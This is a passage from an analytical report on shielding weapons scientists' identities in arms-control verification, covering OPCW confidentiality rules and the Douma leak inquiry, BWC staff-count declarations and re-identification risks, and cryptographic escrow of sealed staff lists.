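In The Hague, the people who evaluate the inspection can read the report if their posts require it, but they also need written permission if it is Highly Protected. The system records each person who reads it. Inspection reports are not on the Annex's list of documents that go routinely to every member state, and the OPCW must, if necessary, put a report into a less sensitive form before sending it beyond the Secretariat and the inspected state. If another government needs the details to clear up a suspicion, the Director-General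 or a senior delegate must approve access, and the inspected state must agree.

Her employer may also have named her as the contact person in the plant's annual declaration, which goes to other governments. Unless the OPCW redacts her name, they will all have it. In that case, her name is much better protected in an inspector's confidential notes than in the declaration. A government that wants to protect its chemists should start with the declaration and list an office telephone number instead of a person's name.

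A person whose name leaks has no right to demand an investigation, though their government does. The person could still write to the Director-General, who must act on a clear risk of unauthorised disclosure that could harm a national of a member state. A letter with good evidence might be enough to trigger that duty.

The OPCW's confidentiality policy sets no maximum period for keeping records, so the OPCW has no deadline for destroying the chemist's name. The policy requires secure methods of destruction, a register and procedures for witnesses, and it expects the OPCW to review old records from time to time. Her government can put a time limit on a document's classification, but when the limit expires the document loses its marking and may stay in the archive. The OPCW's Legal Adviser also serves as its personal data protection officer and takes requests from outside, so the chemist can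 ask the Adviser to delete her name, but the confidentiality policy doesn't entitle her to deletion.

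## Breaches at the OPCW

The procedure for protecting the chemist's name works best against an OPCW employee who wants to keep their job. The OPCW's two best-known cases were different. In April 2018, Russian intelligence officers tried to break into its network from outside the building. In 2019, a confidential paper on an alleged chemical attack at Douma, in Syria, appeared online. The two inspectors whom the OPCW investigated had already left the organisation.

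### The intrusion attempt of April 2018

On 13 April 2018 the Dutch military intelligence service caught four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, in The Hague. They had entered the country on diplomatic passports, hired a car and parked it at a hotel beside the OPCW's headquarters, according to the Dutch statement reprinted by ASDNews as *Netherlands Defence Intelligence and Security Service disrupts Russian cyber operation targeting OPCW* (2018). The car held equipment for breaking into wireless networks. The Dutch escorted the men out of the country the same day, without their equipment.

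The OPCW was then working on two cases that mattered a great deal to Russia. It was checking Britain's analysis of the nerve agent used against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, and it was about to investigate Douma. Britain's Europe minister, Alan Duncan, said in *Minister for Europe statement* that the four officers had planned to go on to a laboratory in Spiez, Switzerland, that the OPCW uses. He also described two attempts by GRU teams inside Russia. The first targeted the OPCW's computers in April, and the second, in May, used emails to OPCW employees that appeared to come from the Swiss authorities. Anyone who sends such emails needs to know who works at the organisation, so an inspectorate has reason to protect its staff directory as well as the names in its files.

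The Dutch government said nothing in public for almost six months. On 4 October it identified the four men, as Dawn's *Dutch 'thwart Russian cyber attack on chemical weapons watchdog'* (2018) reported, and published a 35-page presentation on the operation online, the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *GRU close access cyber operation against OPCW* (2018). The defence minister, Ank Bijleveld, told parliament in the ministry's *Disruption of a GRU cyber operation in The Hague* (2018) that exposing the officers would hamper any further operations abroad. Publicity can be used against a weapons scientist in much the same way, because once the name and job are public, other governments know whom to watch.

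Russia denied that there had been an operation. Its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said on 8 October that the men had been on a "routine" trip and had not hidden from anyone. According to RFE/RL, he also said that the Dutch had detained them without explanation and refused to let them contact their embassy, and that it all looked like a misunderstanding. His reported remarks did not explain the equipment in the car.

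There is no public evidence that the officers took anything. The Dutch said they had stopped the operation while the men were still preparing to enter the network, but also that the equipment was already running, which leaves a little room for doubt. On the day of the announcement, the OPCW (2018) said it had seen more "cyber-related activities" since early that year, had told its members and taken measures in response. It did not say whether it had lost any data. Duncan called the remote operations "attempted intrusions" and did not report any theft.

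The OPCW has since acknowledged an intrusion into the building itself on 3 December 2021. In its report for 2023, the OPCW (2024) wrote that its own security assessment and one by the Dutch security services had reached the same conclusions about what needed fixing. According to its next report, by the end of 2024 it had installed a secure entrance lobby with new turnstiles and floor-to-ceiling glass, but still needed €6 million for work including new gates, a perimeter fence and intrusion detection. Neither report mentions any loss of confidential papers.

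### The Douma paper

The attack at Douma on 7 April 2018 reportedly killed more than 40 people. Western governments blamed Syria's government, which denied it. The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission concluded on 1 March 2019 that there were reasonable grounds to believe that a toxic chemical had been used as a weapon. The chemical was probably chlorine and might have come from two yellow gas cylinders found at the scene. Three outside experts had advised the mission that the cylinders could have made the holes in the roofs by falling on them.

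In May 2019 a group of critics, the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media, published an internal OPCW paper with a different conclusion. Its author, the South African inspector Ian Henderson, argued that somebody had more likely placed the cylinders by hand. This suited Syria and its ally Russia because it supported the claim that rebels had staged the attack. According to al-bab's *OPCW chief speaks about Douma leaked document* (2019), the group presented the paper as proof that France, Britain and the United States had "hijacked" the OPCW.

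Fernando Arias, then Director-General, opened a formal investigation in July 2019. The Deputy Director-General led it with two investigators from outside the organisation, according to her statement to member states (OPCW, 2020). They interviewed 29 people, including current and former staff and outsiders, and examined emails and other electronic evidence. The OPCW published the findings on 6 February 2020 in its *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020), which refers to two former officials as Inspectors A and B. Neither cooperated with the investigation. The OPCW offered to pay for each of them to come to The Hague and comment on the draft. A did not reply, and B set conditions that the OPCW considered incompatible with its procedures.

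Inspector A had written the leaked paper. The investigators found that he had played a minor supporting role in the Douma mission, helping to take measurements and process the cylinders. In July 2018 he approached companies about an engineering study without permission, and the team leader told him to stop contacting outsiders. The next month he recruited university professors to help him and let them believe that the OPCW had officially engaged them. He later got written authorisation from a senior official who did not know about the team leader's order and assured the official that he would share only open-source material. But when the investigators examined the USB drive he had given the professors, they found documents and images then classified as Highly Protected, the highest of the OPCW's three levels. He had also exchanged drafts with the professors through a personal Gmail account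 and shown the assessment to at least seven colleagues who had no need to know its contents.

Inspector B belonged to the mission but never left its command post in Damascus because he had not completed the training for fieldwork. He helped draft the interim report of July 2018, raised concerns about it and then agreed in writing to the version that the OPCW released. He left the OPCW at the end of August 2018. The investigators found that he continued to discuss Highly Protected information with OPCW employees, some of whom had no need to know it, and that as late as August 2019 he was trying to persuade them to join his campaign against the final report.

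The OPCW called these breaches deliberate and serious, but it did not have enough evidence to find that either man had sent the paper to the website, so the leaker remained unidentified. The investigators showed that at least seven colleagues and two professors had seen the assessment or its drafts, which made the leaker harder to find.

### The inspectors' objections and the answer

Henderson told a United Nations meeting that he was not a whistleblower and still held the OPCW in the highest regard. According to the record circulated by the United Nations (2020), he said that by July 2018 the team had "serious misgivings" that a chemical attack had taken place. He wanted science and engineering to settle the question.

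Emails and drafts that WikiLeaks published in late 2019 show more of the argument. Al-bab's *Leaked OPCW documents* compares them in detail. The site's author, Brian Whitaker, regards much of the campaign around Douma as disinformation, but he quotes the objections at length. On 22 June 2018 one investigator wrote to the Director-General's chief of cabinet about a shortened draft of the interim report, arguing that selective cuts had introduced "an unintended bias". The draft left out the mismatch between the victims' symptoms and the suspected chemical, and most of the discussion of how the cylinders came to be where they were.

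The investigator also objected to particular words. The draft described the cylinders as the "likely" source of the chemical, although there was not enough evidence to say so. It also described the levels of certain chlorine compounds as "high", when most samples contained only a few parts per billion. In the final report, the OPCW called the cylinders a "possible" source and stopped calling the levels high.

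These papers support the claim of a real scientific disagreement, but they are poor evidence of a cover-up. Much of the missing material reappeared in the final report, and even the first draft treated an incident without chemicals as only one possible explanation for the deaths. But Whitaker could not easily explain one cut. A passage on how gas from the rooftop cylinder could have spread down through the building appeared in neither published report.

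Arias answered that the Fact-Finding Mission could establish what had happened but had no mandate to assign blame. Henderson's claim that somebody had placed the cylinders by hand "pointed at possible attribution", so the OPCW passed his assessment to a separate team that could assign blame. This is a weak reason for leaving the assessment out, because the mission's own finding that the cylinders could have fallen from the air also implicated the side with aircraft.

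He also answered, more convincingly, that the mission did most of its analysis in the seven months before the final report, after B had left and A had stopped supporting it. A had not seen the outside experts' work on the cylinders, so he could not have addressed it in his assessment. But the investigators only examined whether the two men had broken the confidentiality rules. They did not assess the science, so their findings do not show whether either man was right about the cylinders.

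The inspectors' supporters kept asking for a hearing. The Courage Foundation, which had hosted a panel on the case in October 2019, published a plea to Arias to let the Douma inspectors put their concerns to him in person. He could easily have met them without disclosing anything to the public.

### Syria's questions

On 16 April 2020, Syria sent the OPCW 11 written questions about the investigation (Permanent Mission of Syria to the OPCW, *Note Verbal*, 2020). The Syrian government was accused of the attack, so it had an interest in discrediting the investigation, but some of its questions were good.

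Syria asked why sharing information with professors counted as a breach when the OPCW had itself consulted outside engineers. The OPCW answered that it had authorised the engineers and put protections in place, whereas Inspector A had acted without authorisation and used a private email account. This distinction is valid whichever experts were right, because it depends only on whether the organisation knew where its information had gone.

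Syria also asked what stopped the outside investigators from leaking. According to the reply, they had signed secrecy agreements, received security training and worked on encrypted laptops, and the OPCW had kept all the evidence.

The most awkward question was Henderson's status. Syria said that on 27 April 2018 the OPCW had sent it an amended notice adding his name to the team for technical visits in Douma. Syria listed his work there and asked how he could have done it without being a member of the Fact-Finding Mission. The investigators had relied on the mandates for the mission's deployments, which did not name him. Both accounts could be accurate, because a notice telling the host government who will visit a site does not necessarily define who belongs to the mission. Henderson's formal status matters less to the scientific argument than the OPCW's emphasis on it suggests, because he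 had handled and measured the cylinders either way.

The OPCW left other questions largely unanswered. Syria asked it to circulate the three experts' reports with names and addresses removed, which would have let others check the engineering while protecting the experts' identities. The OPCW did not address this request in its reply. Syria also asked whether American officials had briefed the team on 5 July 2018, the day before the interim report came out. The OPCW replied only that its Executive Council had invited member states to provide relevant information and that the mission met states on that basis.

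### How long the labels lasted

The OPCW said it used the labels A and B to protect the inspectors' identities and their right to due process. The label came too late to conceal Inspector A's identity. When the OPCW introduced it in February 2020, it identified A as the author of the engineering assessment, and al-bab had named Henderson as that author by June 2019. Henderson had also chosen to speak publicly under his own name.

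The OPCW then made Inspector A even easier to identify. Syria's questions, which named Henderson, appeared on the OPCW's public website at Syria's request. In its reply, the OPCW refused to identify either inspector. But when it answered the question about whether Henderson had belonged to the mission, it stated that, of the two, only Inspector B had, which came close to confirming that Henderson was Inspector A.

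Inspector B's label protected him somewhat better, because the leaked papers identified him less clearly and the OPCW refused to name him in its official record. But the investigation report gave the month and year when he joined, left, returned and left again, and mentioned an earlier promotion and his return at a lower grade. Former colleagues could probably have recognised him from only some of these details.

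Syria's government had met the team in Damascus and kept minutes. In its questions, it described B as a specialist in biochemical sampling, a detail the OPCW had not included in its report, so it had probably worked out who he was within ten weeks of the report's publication. To keep his identity from Syria, the OPCW would have had to leave out most of his career as well as his name.

### Secrecy and dissent

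The OPCW had far more power over the inspectors while they worked there than after they left. A team leader could order Inspector A to stop contacting outsiders, and managers could restrict his access to information. According to al-bab, the leaked documents confirm that the OPCW suspended one staff member during the dispute and had the person escorted out of the office. Both A and B had left by July 2019, when the formal investigation opened. The rules still required them to cooperate, but the investigators could not force them to.

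The OPCW's penalties for former staff are also weak. Someone who has finished their career there may not care much about a written censure or a ban on returning. The OPCW did not announce any penalty for A or B in its investigation report.

The rules also weaken over time. If both men signed the standard five-year secrecy agreement (reprinted in OPCW 2015), B's expired in August 2023 and A's in May 2024. They still have a general duty of discretion under the staff rules, but a scientist named in a file may need protection for decades.

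The rules also left a dissenting inspector with few legitimate options. Inspector A needed authorisation to consult an outside expert, and the team leader who had refused it was responsible for the findings A disputed. Showing the assessment to colleagues with no need to know was a breach too. He could argue his case within the team, but if he lost, he had no obvious way to get an independent check.

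There are good reasons for such restrictions. The mission had interviewed victims and witnesses in a country at war, and some of them could have faced reprisals if their names had leaked. Inspector A had not seen those interviews, so his paper probably put no witness in danger. But an organisation cannot let each employee decide which parts of a confidential file are harmless, especially when the employee is angry about how the file has been used.

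An inspectorate could reduce the conflict by appointing a few scientists who are cleared to read its files but do not report to the head of the investigation. An inspector could take an objection to them without breaking the need-to-know rule, and they could record their answer. This would make it harder for an inspector to say that nobody had listened, though it would not satisfy one determined to go public. If a dispute concerned people, the reviewers could see the names while everyone else read a version without them.

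The critics also accused the OPCW of leaking. The Courage Foundation alleged that a letter leaked from the organisation in late 2020, apparently to smear one of the former scientists. The foundation was campaigning for the inspectors, so its account of the motive may be biased. But if the letter did come from inside, somebody at the OPCW had broken the same rules, perhaps to attack a critic.

### What the OPCW changed, and its record since

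After the Douma investigation, the OPCW announced that all staff would have to take confidentiality training and acknowledge the rules in a yearly statement. It also began reviewing its code of conduct and confidentiality rules, and comparing them with those of six other international organisations. In its report for 2020, the OPCW said its internal auditors had supported both reviews. None of the remedies announced in February 2020 gave dissenting scientists a new way to raise objections. The main confidentiality policy still dates from 2017.

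In 2024, the OPCW also adopted a new information classification policy, mainly to protect unclassified material that staff handle every day. This could matter for people's names, which often appear in contact lists and travel papers that nobody thinks of as secret. The list that hackers stole from the IAEA in 2012 was this kind of document.

The Director-General must report to the Conference every year on how the Secretariat handles confidential information. The OPCW's general annual reports also give some figures on breaches. In 2023, its security office investigated 26 incidents that turned out to be breaches. Member states' mistakes in handling confidential information accounted for 25 of them, and the OPCW said these did not have a high impact. It did not describe the other one. In 2024, member states' mistakes fell to 10, but the OPCW did not give a comparable total that included breaches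 by its own staff.

These figures are more useful for judging how routine paperwork is handled than for judging the danger to people, because a document sent to the wrong official counts the same as a leak on the scale of Douma.

The OPCW also publishes figures for cyberattacks. In 2023 it detected more than 3,600 attempts to hack its accounts and more than 4,500 phishing emails. The attacks were more sophisticated than the year before and aimed more precisely at particular employees, and the OPCW reported the same pattern in 2024. Neither year's figures would include intrusions that the OPCW did not detect.

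## Counting staff by role: declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention

Under the Biological Weapons Convention, governments report on staff mostly without naming them, which leaves few names that could leak. The Convention has banned biological and toxin weapons since 1975, and its members have agreed to fill in yearly forms known as confidence-building measures. A government with a biological defence programme, which might study anthrax to make a vaccine, uses one of these forms to state how many scientists, engineers and technicians work at each of its main laboratories.

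Nobody inspects the laboratories to check the declarations. The Convention had 189 member states in September 2025 but no organisation to implement it, only a four-person support unit in the UN's Geneva office, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). The members agreed in 1986 to exchange information, hoping to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions" about each other's work. They expanded the declaration forms in 1991 and last revised them in 2011.

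### The form for biological defence laboratories

The staff questions are in Form A, part 2 (iii), of *Revised forms for the submission of the Confidence-Building Measures* (2012), from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. A state completes this part for each facility, governmental or not, that devotes a substantial proportion of its resources to the defence programme. The state gives the facility's name, location, laboratory floor area at each of the three higher biosafety levels, and total number of personnel. It divides that total into military and civilian staff, and separately into scientists, engineers, technicians, and administrative and support staff.

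The state also lists the scientific disciplines of the scientists and engineers, but not how many work in each. If contractors work at the site, it gives "an approximate number". The remaining fields cover funding, the micro-organisms and toxins under study, the laboratory's publication policy, and its publicly available papers from the past 12 months. The list of papers must include their authors, and no other part of the form for a laboratory requires people's names.

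The Biological Weapons Convention declaration comes closer than any other existing declaration to reporting weapons-related staff by role and in total. It is mainly an aggregated declaration, since a full role-based one would list individual posts, such as "head of aerosol testing". The IAEA's form for nuclear research includes neither staff numbers nor posts, so it shows what a project is for but not how many people work on it.

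Two honest governments could fill in the staff fields differently. According to the introduction to the form, the total includes people "contracted full time for more than six months", but contractors also have their own line, so someone on a one-year contract could be counted in both places. In a shared facility, the state reports only the biological defence portion. The form has no rule for a virologist who spends half her time on defence work, so a government could reasonably count her fully, count her as half or leave her out.

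### Who reports and who reads the reports

Each report covers a calendar year and is due by 15 April of the next, according to UNODA's *How to submit*. Daniel Feakes, who heads the support unit, told members in August 2025 that a record 113 states had reported in 2024, about 60% of the membership. Only 35 had never sent a report, down from 62 in 2020. His briefing is transcribed in the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025). By 12 September 2025 the year's total had reached 108, and the support unit expected a new record. The reports reveal less about staff than these figures suggest, because a state without a defence programme just reports that it has none.

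Each state decides whether the public may read its report. When Feakes spoke, 102 reports had arrived that year and 35% were public, which is about 36 states, or fewer than one member in five. The other reports were on a password-protected website open to all member governments, where more than 440 people from 126 states had accounts. Restricting a report therefore keeps it from journalists and academics, but not from rival governments that belong to the Convention.

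Few officials seem to read other countries' reports. At a workshop in late 2024, the support unit polled about 60 of the national officials who deal with the reports. Only 7%, or about four people, said they regularly looked at those from other countries, and 29% said they never did. Feakes cautioned that the group was not necessarily representative. If anything, officials who prepare reports are probably more interested in them than most.

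Feakes also told the meeting that the reports are "neither declarations nor a substitute for verification". The forms use the word "declaration" freely, so he presumably meant that the reports were not designed for judging whether a state complies. He added that in many countries the official who compiles the report has no legal authority to demand information from other parts of the government. A wrong total may therefore mean only that a defence ministry did not respond to a request. Shearer and colleagues (2024), in *BWC confidence building measures*, concluded that the reports had made no meaningful difference to confidence in compliance, citing low participation and doubts about whether the reports were complete and accurate.

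A staff total is useful to a verifier only if the verifier can compare it with other information. Hans Blix could tell that Iraq's list of weapons experts was incomplete because earlier inspectors had compiled a much longer one. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, a government could declare 42 people at a laboratory where 60 work, or leave the laboratory out, and the support unit would have no way to find out. Other governments might know from their own intelligence that the declaration was wrong, but they would have to reveal some of that intelligence to prove it.

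The list of papers provides a limited check on the declared staff numbers. If a laboratory declares 12 scientists but 30 different authors give its address in a single year, another government has good reason to ask about the difference. Students and visiting researchers might explain it. The check works only for open research, and a team working on a weapon would be unlikely to publish.

### How counts can identify people

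Suppose a small defence laboratory reports the following figures in two successive years. The rows are fields from the form.

| Field | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total personnel | 41 | 42 |
| Military | 6 | 6 |
| Civilian | 35 | 36 |
| Scientists | 14 | 15 |
| Engineers | 3 | 3 |
| Technicians | 12 | 12 |
| Administrative and support staff | 12 | 12 |
| Disciplines | Bacteriology, immunology | Bacteriology, immunology, virology |

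The total has risen by one, which could mean one arrival or, for example, five arrivals and four departures. A single arrival is more likely, because in the breakdown only the numbers of civilians and scientists have changed. Virology is also new on the list of disciplines, so an outsider can reasonably guess that the laboratory has hired a civilian virologist.

The outsider then turns to the list of papers in the same report, which includes one paper on a virus, with five authors. The addresses in the journal show that four work at a university and the fifth works at the laboratory. The fifth did not appear on the previous year's list. The outsider now has a name without having seen a staff list or broken into anything.

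If the virologist has not published yet, the outsider may have to wait for a later report. The guess could also be wrong, because an immunologist already on the staff might have moved into virology. But a probable name may be enough for someone compiling a list of people to recruit or watch.

Small numbers can identify people even without a second year's figures. If a laboratory reports one engineer, any supplier who has dealt with that engineer knows who it is. The form gives some protection by listing disciplines without the number of people in each, so "virology" could mean one person or ten. An inspectorate might well want those numbers, and a count of one for virology would point to a single person.

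Comparing the two breakdowns can reveal more than either does alone. The form has no field for military scientists, but if a laboratory has 42 staff, of whom 40 are military and 15 are scientists, at least 13 of the scientists must be military, because only two of the staff are civilians.

The people easiest to identify this way have already published their names and their employer's address in a journal, so the form adds fairly little to their risk. It may add more for colleagues who do not publish. If the laboratory declares 15 scientists and only 11 of them appear as authors, a foreign intelligence service learns that it should look for four more, still unnamed, whose work has not produced public papers.

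### What it costs to blur the figures

Statistical offices have the same problem with census tables for small towns, and an agreement could borrow their methods. One is to set a minimum cell size, so that a state does not report any number below, say, five. In the example, the laboratory would leave out its three engineers. But anyone could recover the figure by subtracting the other categories from the total (42 − 15 − 12 − 12 = 3), so the laboratory would also have to hide a second category, such as technicians. A reader would then know only that engineers and technicians together number 15. If the laboratory later replaced nine technicians with nine engineers, perhaps because it was starting to build production equipment, it would have 12 engineers and three technicians. It could hide both figures again because one would still be below five, and a verifier would see no change.

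Wider categories also hide small groups. A state could combine scientists and engineers as "technical staff", replace virology with "life sciences", and report totals in bands such as 40 to 49. These bands would hide the move from 41 to 42, but they would also hide a move from 41 to 49. A laboratory that grew from 49 to 50 would still move into the next band, revealing that at least one person had arrived.

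A state could instead add a small random number, called noise, to each count. Suppose the noise is a whole number from −2 to +2, each equally likely. Its variance is 2, so the difference between two years' reports has a variance of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. An increase of one person would not stand out from the noise, but an increase of ten would still show up as at least six.

The state then has to decide whether to change the noise every year. If it adds the same number each time, the noise cancels when a reader compares two years. For example, adding 2 turns 41 and 42 into 43 and 44, which still shows the new hire. If it draws a new number each year, a reader can average the reports of a laboratory whose staff has not changed. After eight years, that average has a standard deviation of √(2/8) = 0.5, so it is usually close to the true figure.

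Noise also lets a dishonest state hide people. If a laboratory reports 40 staff and inspectors count 42, the difference could be noise or two people the state meant to conceal, so no single laboratory's report would prove anything. If a state hid two people at each of 30 laboratories, a verifier would probably notice, because the noise in the total has a standard deviation of about eight (√60), and a shortfall of 60 would be almost impossible by chance.

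Blurring does very little harm under the present Convention, because nobody checks the exact figures against anything. It would be a bigger problem for inspectors if they wanted to check a declared total against a payroll or a gate log. The obvious compromise is to give inspectors exact figures and everyone else blurred ones. This is not possible under the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, so all its members see the same report.

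### The draft protocol's confidentiality rules

The Convention nearly acquired an inspectorate. In the 1990s its members began to negotiate a protocol that would have created an organisation, with its own Director-General, to receive declarations and visit sites. *Article IV* (Pearson and Sims, 2000) reprints the draft's confidentiality rules as they stood in early 2000. They closely follow the OPCW's rules and, like them, provide for a Confidentiality Commission to handle disputes.

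The draft was stricter than the OPCW's rules in several places. The OPCW must tell a state before it lets an employee see confidential information about that state, but under the draft the state could also refuse within 30 days. The proposed organisation would have recorded each time someone opened or closed a confidential file, and kept the records for ten years. Its employees would have signed secrecy agreements with no end date, whereas the OPCW's last five years after a person leaves. A government could also have started a dispute over a breach that harmed one of its citizens, although the citizen could not have done so alone.

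These rules would have protected scientists more from the organisation's staff than from other governments. Every member would still have received the yearly declarations, including any classified parts, and neither the article nor its annex had a rule on small counts. If the declarations had included staff totals, a foreign ministry could have used them to work out information about the virologist as easily as it can now.

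The negotiations collapsed in 2001 when the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft protocol. In a statement quoted by Dando and Whitby (2025), he said it would "put national security and confidential business information at risk". The United States had already accepted similar rules for handling files under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so the wording of Article IV was probably not his main concern. Rules for files also do not limit what a visitor learns by walking through a laboratory. Mahley also said the protocol would not improve the ability to verify compliance, and better confidentiality rules could not have resolved that objection.

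Members are again negotiating how to strengthen the Convention. At the August 2025 meeting, Switzerland suggested turning some of the current forms into binding declarations that could support verification, and Panama suggested using them to help decide where to inspect. Russia wanted a new form for states to declare their military biological work in other countries. A year later, Russia was still pressing members to consider that proposal, and the United States was questioning the phrase "legally-binding" in the text on verification, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The working group is due to meet again from 7 to 11 December 2026 and to report to a review conference in 2027.

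## Sealed declarations: how cryptographic escrow works

An escrowed declaration can protect people while staying exact, unlike a blurred staff count. The state lists all its staff by name but at first publishes only a cryptographic commitment, a short code that commits the state to the list without revealing it. The state reveals entries one at a time as inspections proceed.

According to Perry and Zhukov's *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025), the physicist Richard Garwin proposed commitments in 1990 for declaring NATO and Soviet forces in Europe, and an American academy study suggested them for warhead stockpiles in 2005. Philippe, Glaser and Felten described a detailed version in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2019).

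### Declaring sites without handing over a target list

Governments often refuse to declare the information an agreement most depends on. In September 1994, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to exchange detailed information on their warhead stockpiles. The United States presented a draft agreement in June 1995, but Russia declined to discuss it, according to the National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005).

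Philippe and colleagues designed their scheme mainly for North Korea. The United States wanted a complete declaration of its nuclear sites at the outset. For North Korea, that meant giving a list of targets to a country that might attack if the talks failed.

Under the scheme, North Korea would write the complete declaration, keep it at home and publish the code. A diplomat could carry the code to the talks on a piece of paper. Before each inspection, North Korea would open the entry for one site. Inspectors would check the entry against the code, then visit the site to see whether the entry was accurate. The two sides would repeat this until every entry was open. If the talks collapsed halfway, the United States would know only about the sites whose entries had been opened.

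Each entry can also have layers. In Philippe and colleagues' example, the first layer of a storage site's entry describes the type of facility, its location and its status. A second layer, which stays sealed for longer, gives the numbers of warheads and missiles. A staff entry could give the post in the first layer and the name in the second. Inspectors could then confirm that the list included a head of aerosol testing before they learned who held the post.

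The scheme assumes that inspectors can visit the sites, that the state keeps its original declaration safe, and that weapons stay where they are. North Korea would promise not to move them, and satellites could watch for movements. The last assumption works poorly for a staff list, because people change jobs and satellites could not detect this. A state would have to seal a new list regularly. Philippe and colleagues suggest signing each new declaration together with a code for the previous one, which would stop the state from rewriting its earlier declarations.

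### Hash functions and nonces

The codes come from a hash function, which turns a document of any length into a code of fixed length. SHA-256, an American standard, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same document always gives the same code, and changing one letter gives a completely different code. Nobody should be able to work out the document from the code, which keeps the list secret, or find two documents with the same code, which stops the state from swapping one list for another.

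Secrecy fails if outsiders can guess the document. If a state hashed each employee's name and published the codes, a foreign intelligence service could collect the names of 100,000 researchers from journals and conference programmes, hash them all and look for matches. An ordinary laptop could do the hashing and matching in about a second. Adding job titles would hardly help, since 50 possible titles would make only five million combinations.

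The remedy is a nonce, a long random number that the state adds to an entry before hashing it. An outsider then has to guess the name and the number together. A 256-bit nonce has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, far too many to try.

Every entry needs its own nonce because the state has to reveal the nonce when it opens the entry. If all the entries shared one, the first opening would let anyone guess the rest of the list. For the same reason, a name in a second layer needs a different nonce from the post in the first.

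### A staff list of 1,024 entries

Suppose a laboratory employs 870 people. The state writes an entry for each person, with a name, a post and a nonce. It adds 154 blank entries, also with nonces, to hide the size of the staff. It then shuffles the 1,024 entries because opening one reveals its position, which would be a clue to the name if the list were alphabetical.

The state hashes each entry, which gives 1,024 codes. It then joins the codes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives 512 codes, and repeats this until only one is left. The result is a hash tree, and the last code is its root. The state publishes only the root. If it later altered a single letter in any entry, that entry's code would change, and so would every code above it, including the root.

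Later, the inspectors ask to see entry 700. The state gives them the entry, its nonce and ten further codes. The inspectors hash the entry with its nonce and combine the result with the first of the ten codes, which belongs to the neighbouring entry. This gives a code covering two entries. They combine that with the second code, which covers the adjacent pair, to get a code covering four. Each of the ten codes covers twice as many entries as the one before, so after ten steps the inspectors have a single code covering all 1,024 entries. If it matches the published root, entry 700 was on the list when the state sealed it.

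The ten codes take up 320 bytes, and a list of about a million entries would need only 20 codes. The inspectors learn one name and nothing about the others. The inspectorate then needs to protect that name like any other in its files. Even if the inspectors had opened 20 entries, a hacker who stole everything they held would get at most 20 names instead of 870.

### Testing whether the list is true and complete

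A matching root proves that the list has not changed since the state sealed it, but not that the list was true or complete. A state could invent employees or leave out an entire weapons team before sealing the list, and the root would still match.

Inspectors can find invented or misdescribed employees by opening entries, perhaps at random, and asking to meet the people listed. They cannot find omitted employees this way, because those employees have no entries to open. Instead, they have to identify people by other means and check whether they are on the list. Suppose 1,000 people work in a building and the list omits 30 of them. If inspectors stop 50 people at random and ask the state to prove that each is on the list, they have about a 79% chance of stopping at least one of the 30. If those 30 work at a secret site, the chance is zero, and only outside evidence such as publications, defectors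 or old personnel records could reveal them.

Philippe and colleagues found a way to use such evidence. Their tree has a place for each of the 151,200 points on a grid covering North Korea, although the country probably has only 100 to 200 sites to declare. If the United States suspected a location, it could give North Korea the coordinates and ask it to open that place in the tree. If the site was in the declaration, inspectors would visit it in due course, and if it wasn't, North Korea would have to accept a special inspection.

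A staff list could work similarly if each person's identity number determined their place in the tree. An inspector who had heard about a chemist could then ask whether she was on the list. But a hostile government could use the same question to test its suspicions one name at a time. The agreement would have to limit the number of questions and require evidence for each.

The seal makes outside evidence more useful because the state has to finish its list before it learns what the inspectors know. In 2002, Iraq could have waited to hear which weapons experts UNMOVIC already knew about and added only those names. With a sealed list, an omission would stay on record. States could even seal their lists before negotiations begin. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) suggested that nuclear powers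 seal their inventories early so that they could later prove the history of particular weapons.

People developing such systems have acknowledged their limits. In a briefing on sealed warhead data, the Stimson Center (2021), an American think tank, described the exchange as "not intended as a comprehensive verification solution".

### Refusal to open, and third-party custody

A commitment cannot force a state to open an entry. The state could refuse, or claim to have lost the nonce, and the inspectors would have only a code they could not read. They could not tell whether the state was hiding a false entry or protecting a frightened employee.

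If the penalty for refusing to open an entry were lighter than the penalty for a false one, a dishonest state would open its true entries and refuse to open the false ones. An agreement should therefore set a deadline for opening an entry and treat an unexplained refusal as seriously as a false entry. To protect an employee, it could let an inspector read the entry in the country but not take a copy away. In Perry and Zhukov's warhead system, the parties agree on penalties in advance, and a joint commission can examine any exception that one side does not accept.

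If a neutral third party held the complete list and opened entries when the agreement required it, the state could no longer block an opening or lose the only copy. But this would put a full list of names outside the country, which the escrow is supposed to avoid. The custodian would be an obvious target for hackers and for intelligence services offering bribes. The IAEA had scientists' contact details stolen from a disused server, and Russian officers parked outside the OPCW with equipment for breaking into its network, so a government would have good reason to doubt that its list was safe.

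Encryption would reduce this risk. The state could give the custodian an encrypted list and use a method called secret sharing to divide the key among five governments, so that any three could reconstruct the key but two would learn nothing. Any three of the governments could still conspire to read the list early. The state could also deposit a file of gibberish, and nobody would know until they decrypted the file and compared it with the published root.

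For a list of people, it seems better to leave the names with the state and give the inspectorate only the root. Governments can put pressure on a state that refuses to open an entry, but they can't take back a leaked name.

### Proposals and prototypes

No arms control treaty appears to have used an escrow of this kind. In 2023, however, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies showed the US State Department a working prototype of the warhead-tracking system that Perry and Zhukov describe.

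Under the protocol, the United States and Russia would seal a new entry whenever they moved, repaired or dismantled a warhead. Each entry has 11 fields, including the location, the operation and the personnel responsible. The sample entries use short codes such as "R63S1" for personnel instead of names. Each field has its own nonce, so Russia could ask the United States to open a warhead's location field while the personnel field stayed sealed.

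The state also sends a zero-knowledge proof with each entry, which shows the other side that the sealed entry follows the treaty's rules and reveals nothing else about it. The proof might show, for example, that a warhead's journey took a permitted length of time. In tests, producing a proof took about 37 minutes on a rented server, and checking one took less than 25 milliseconds.

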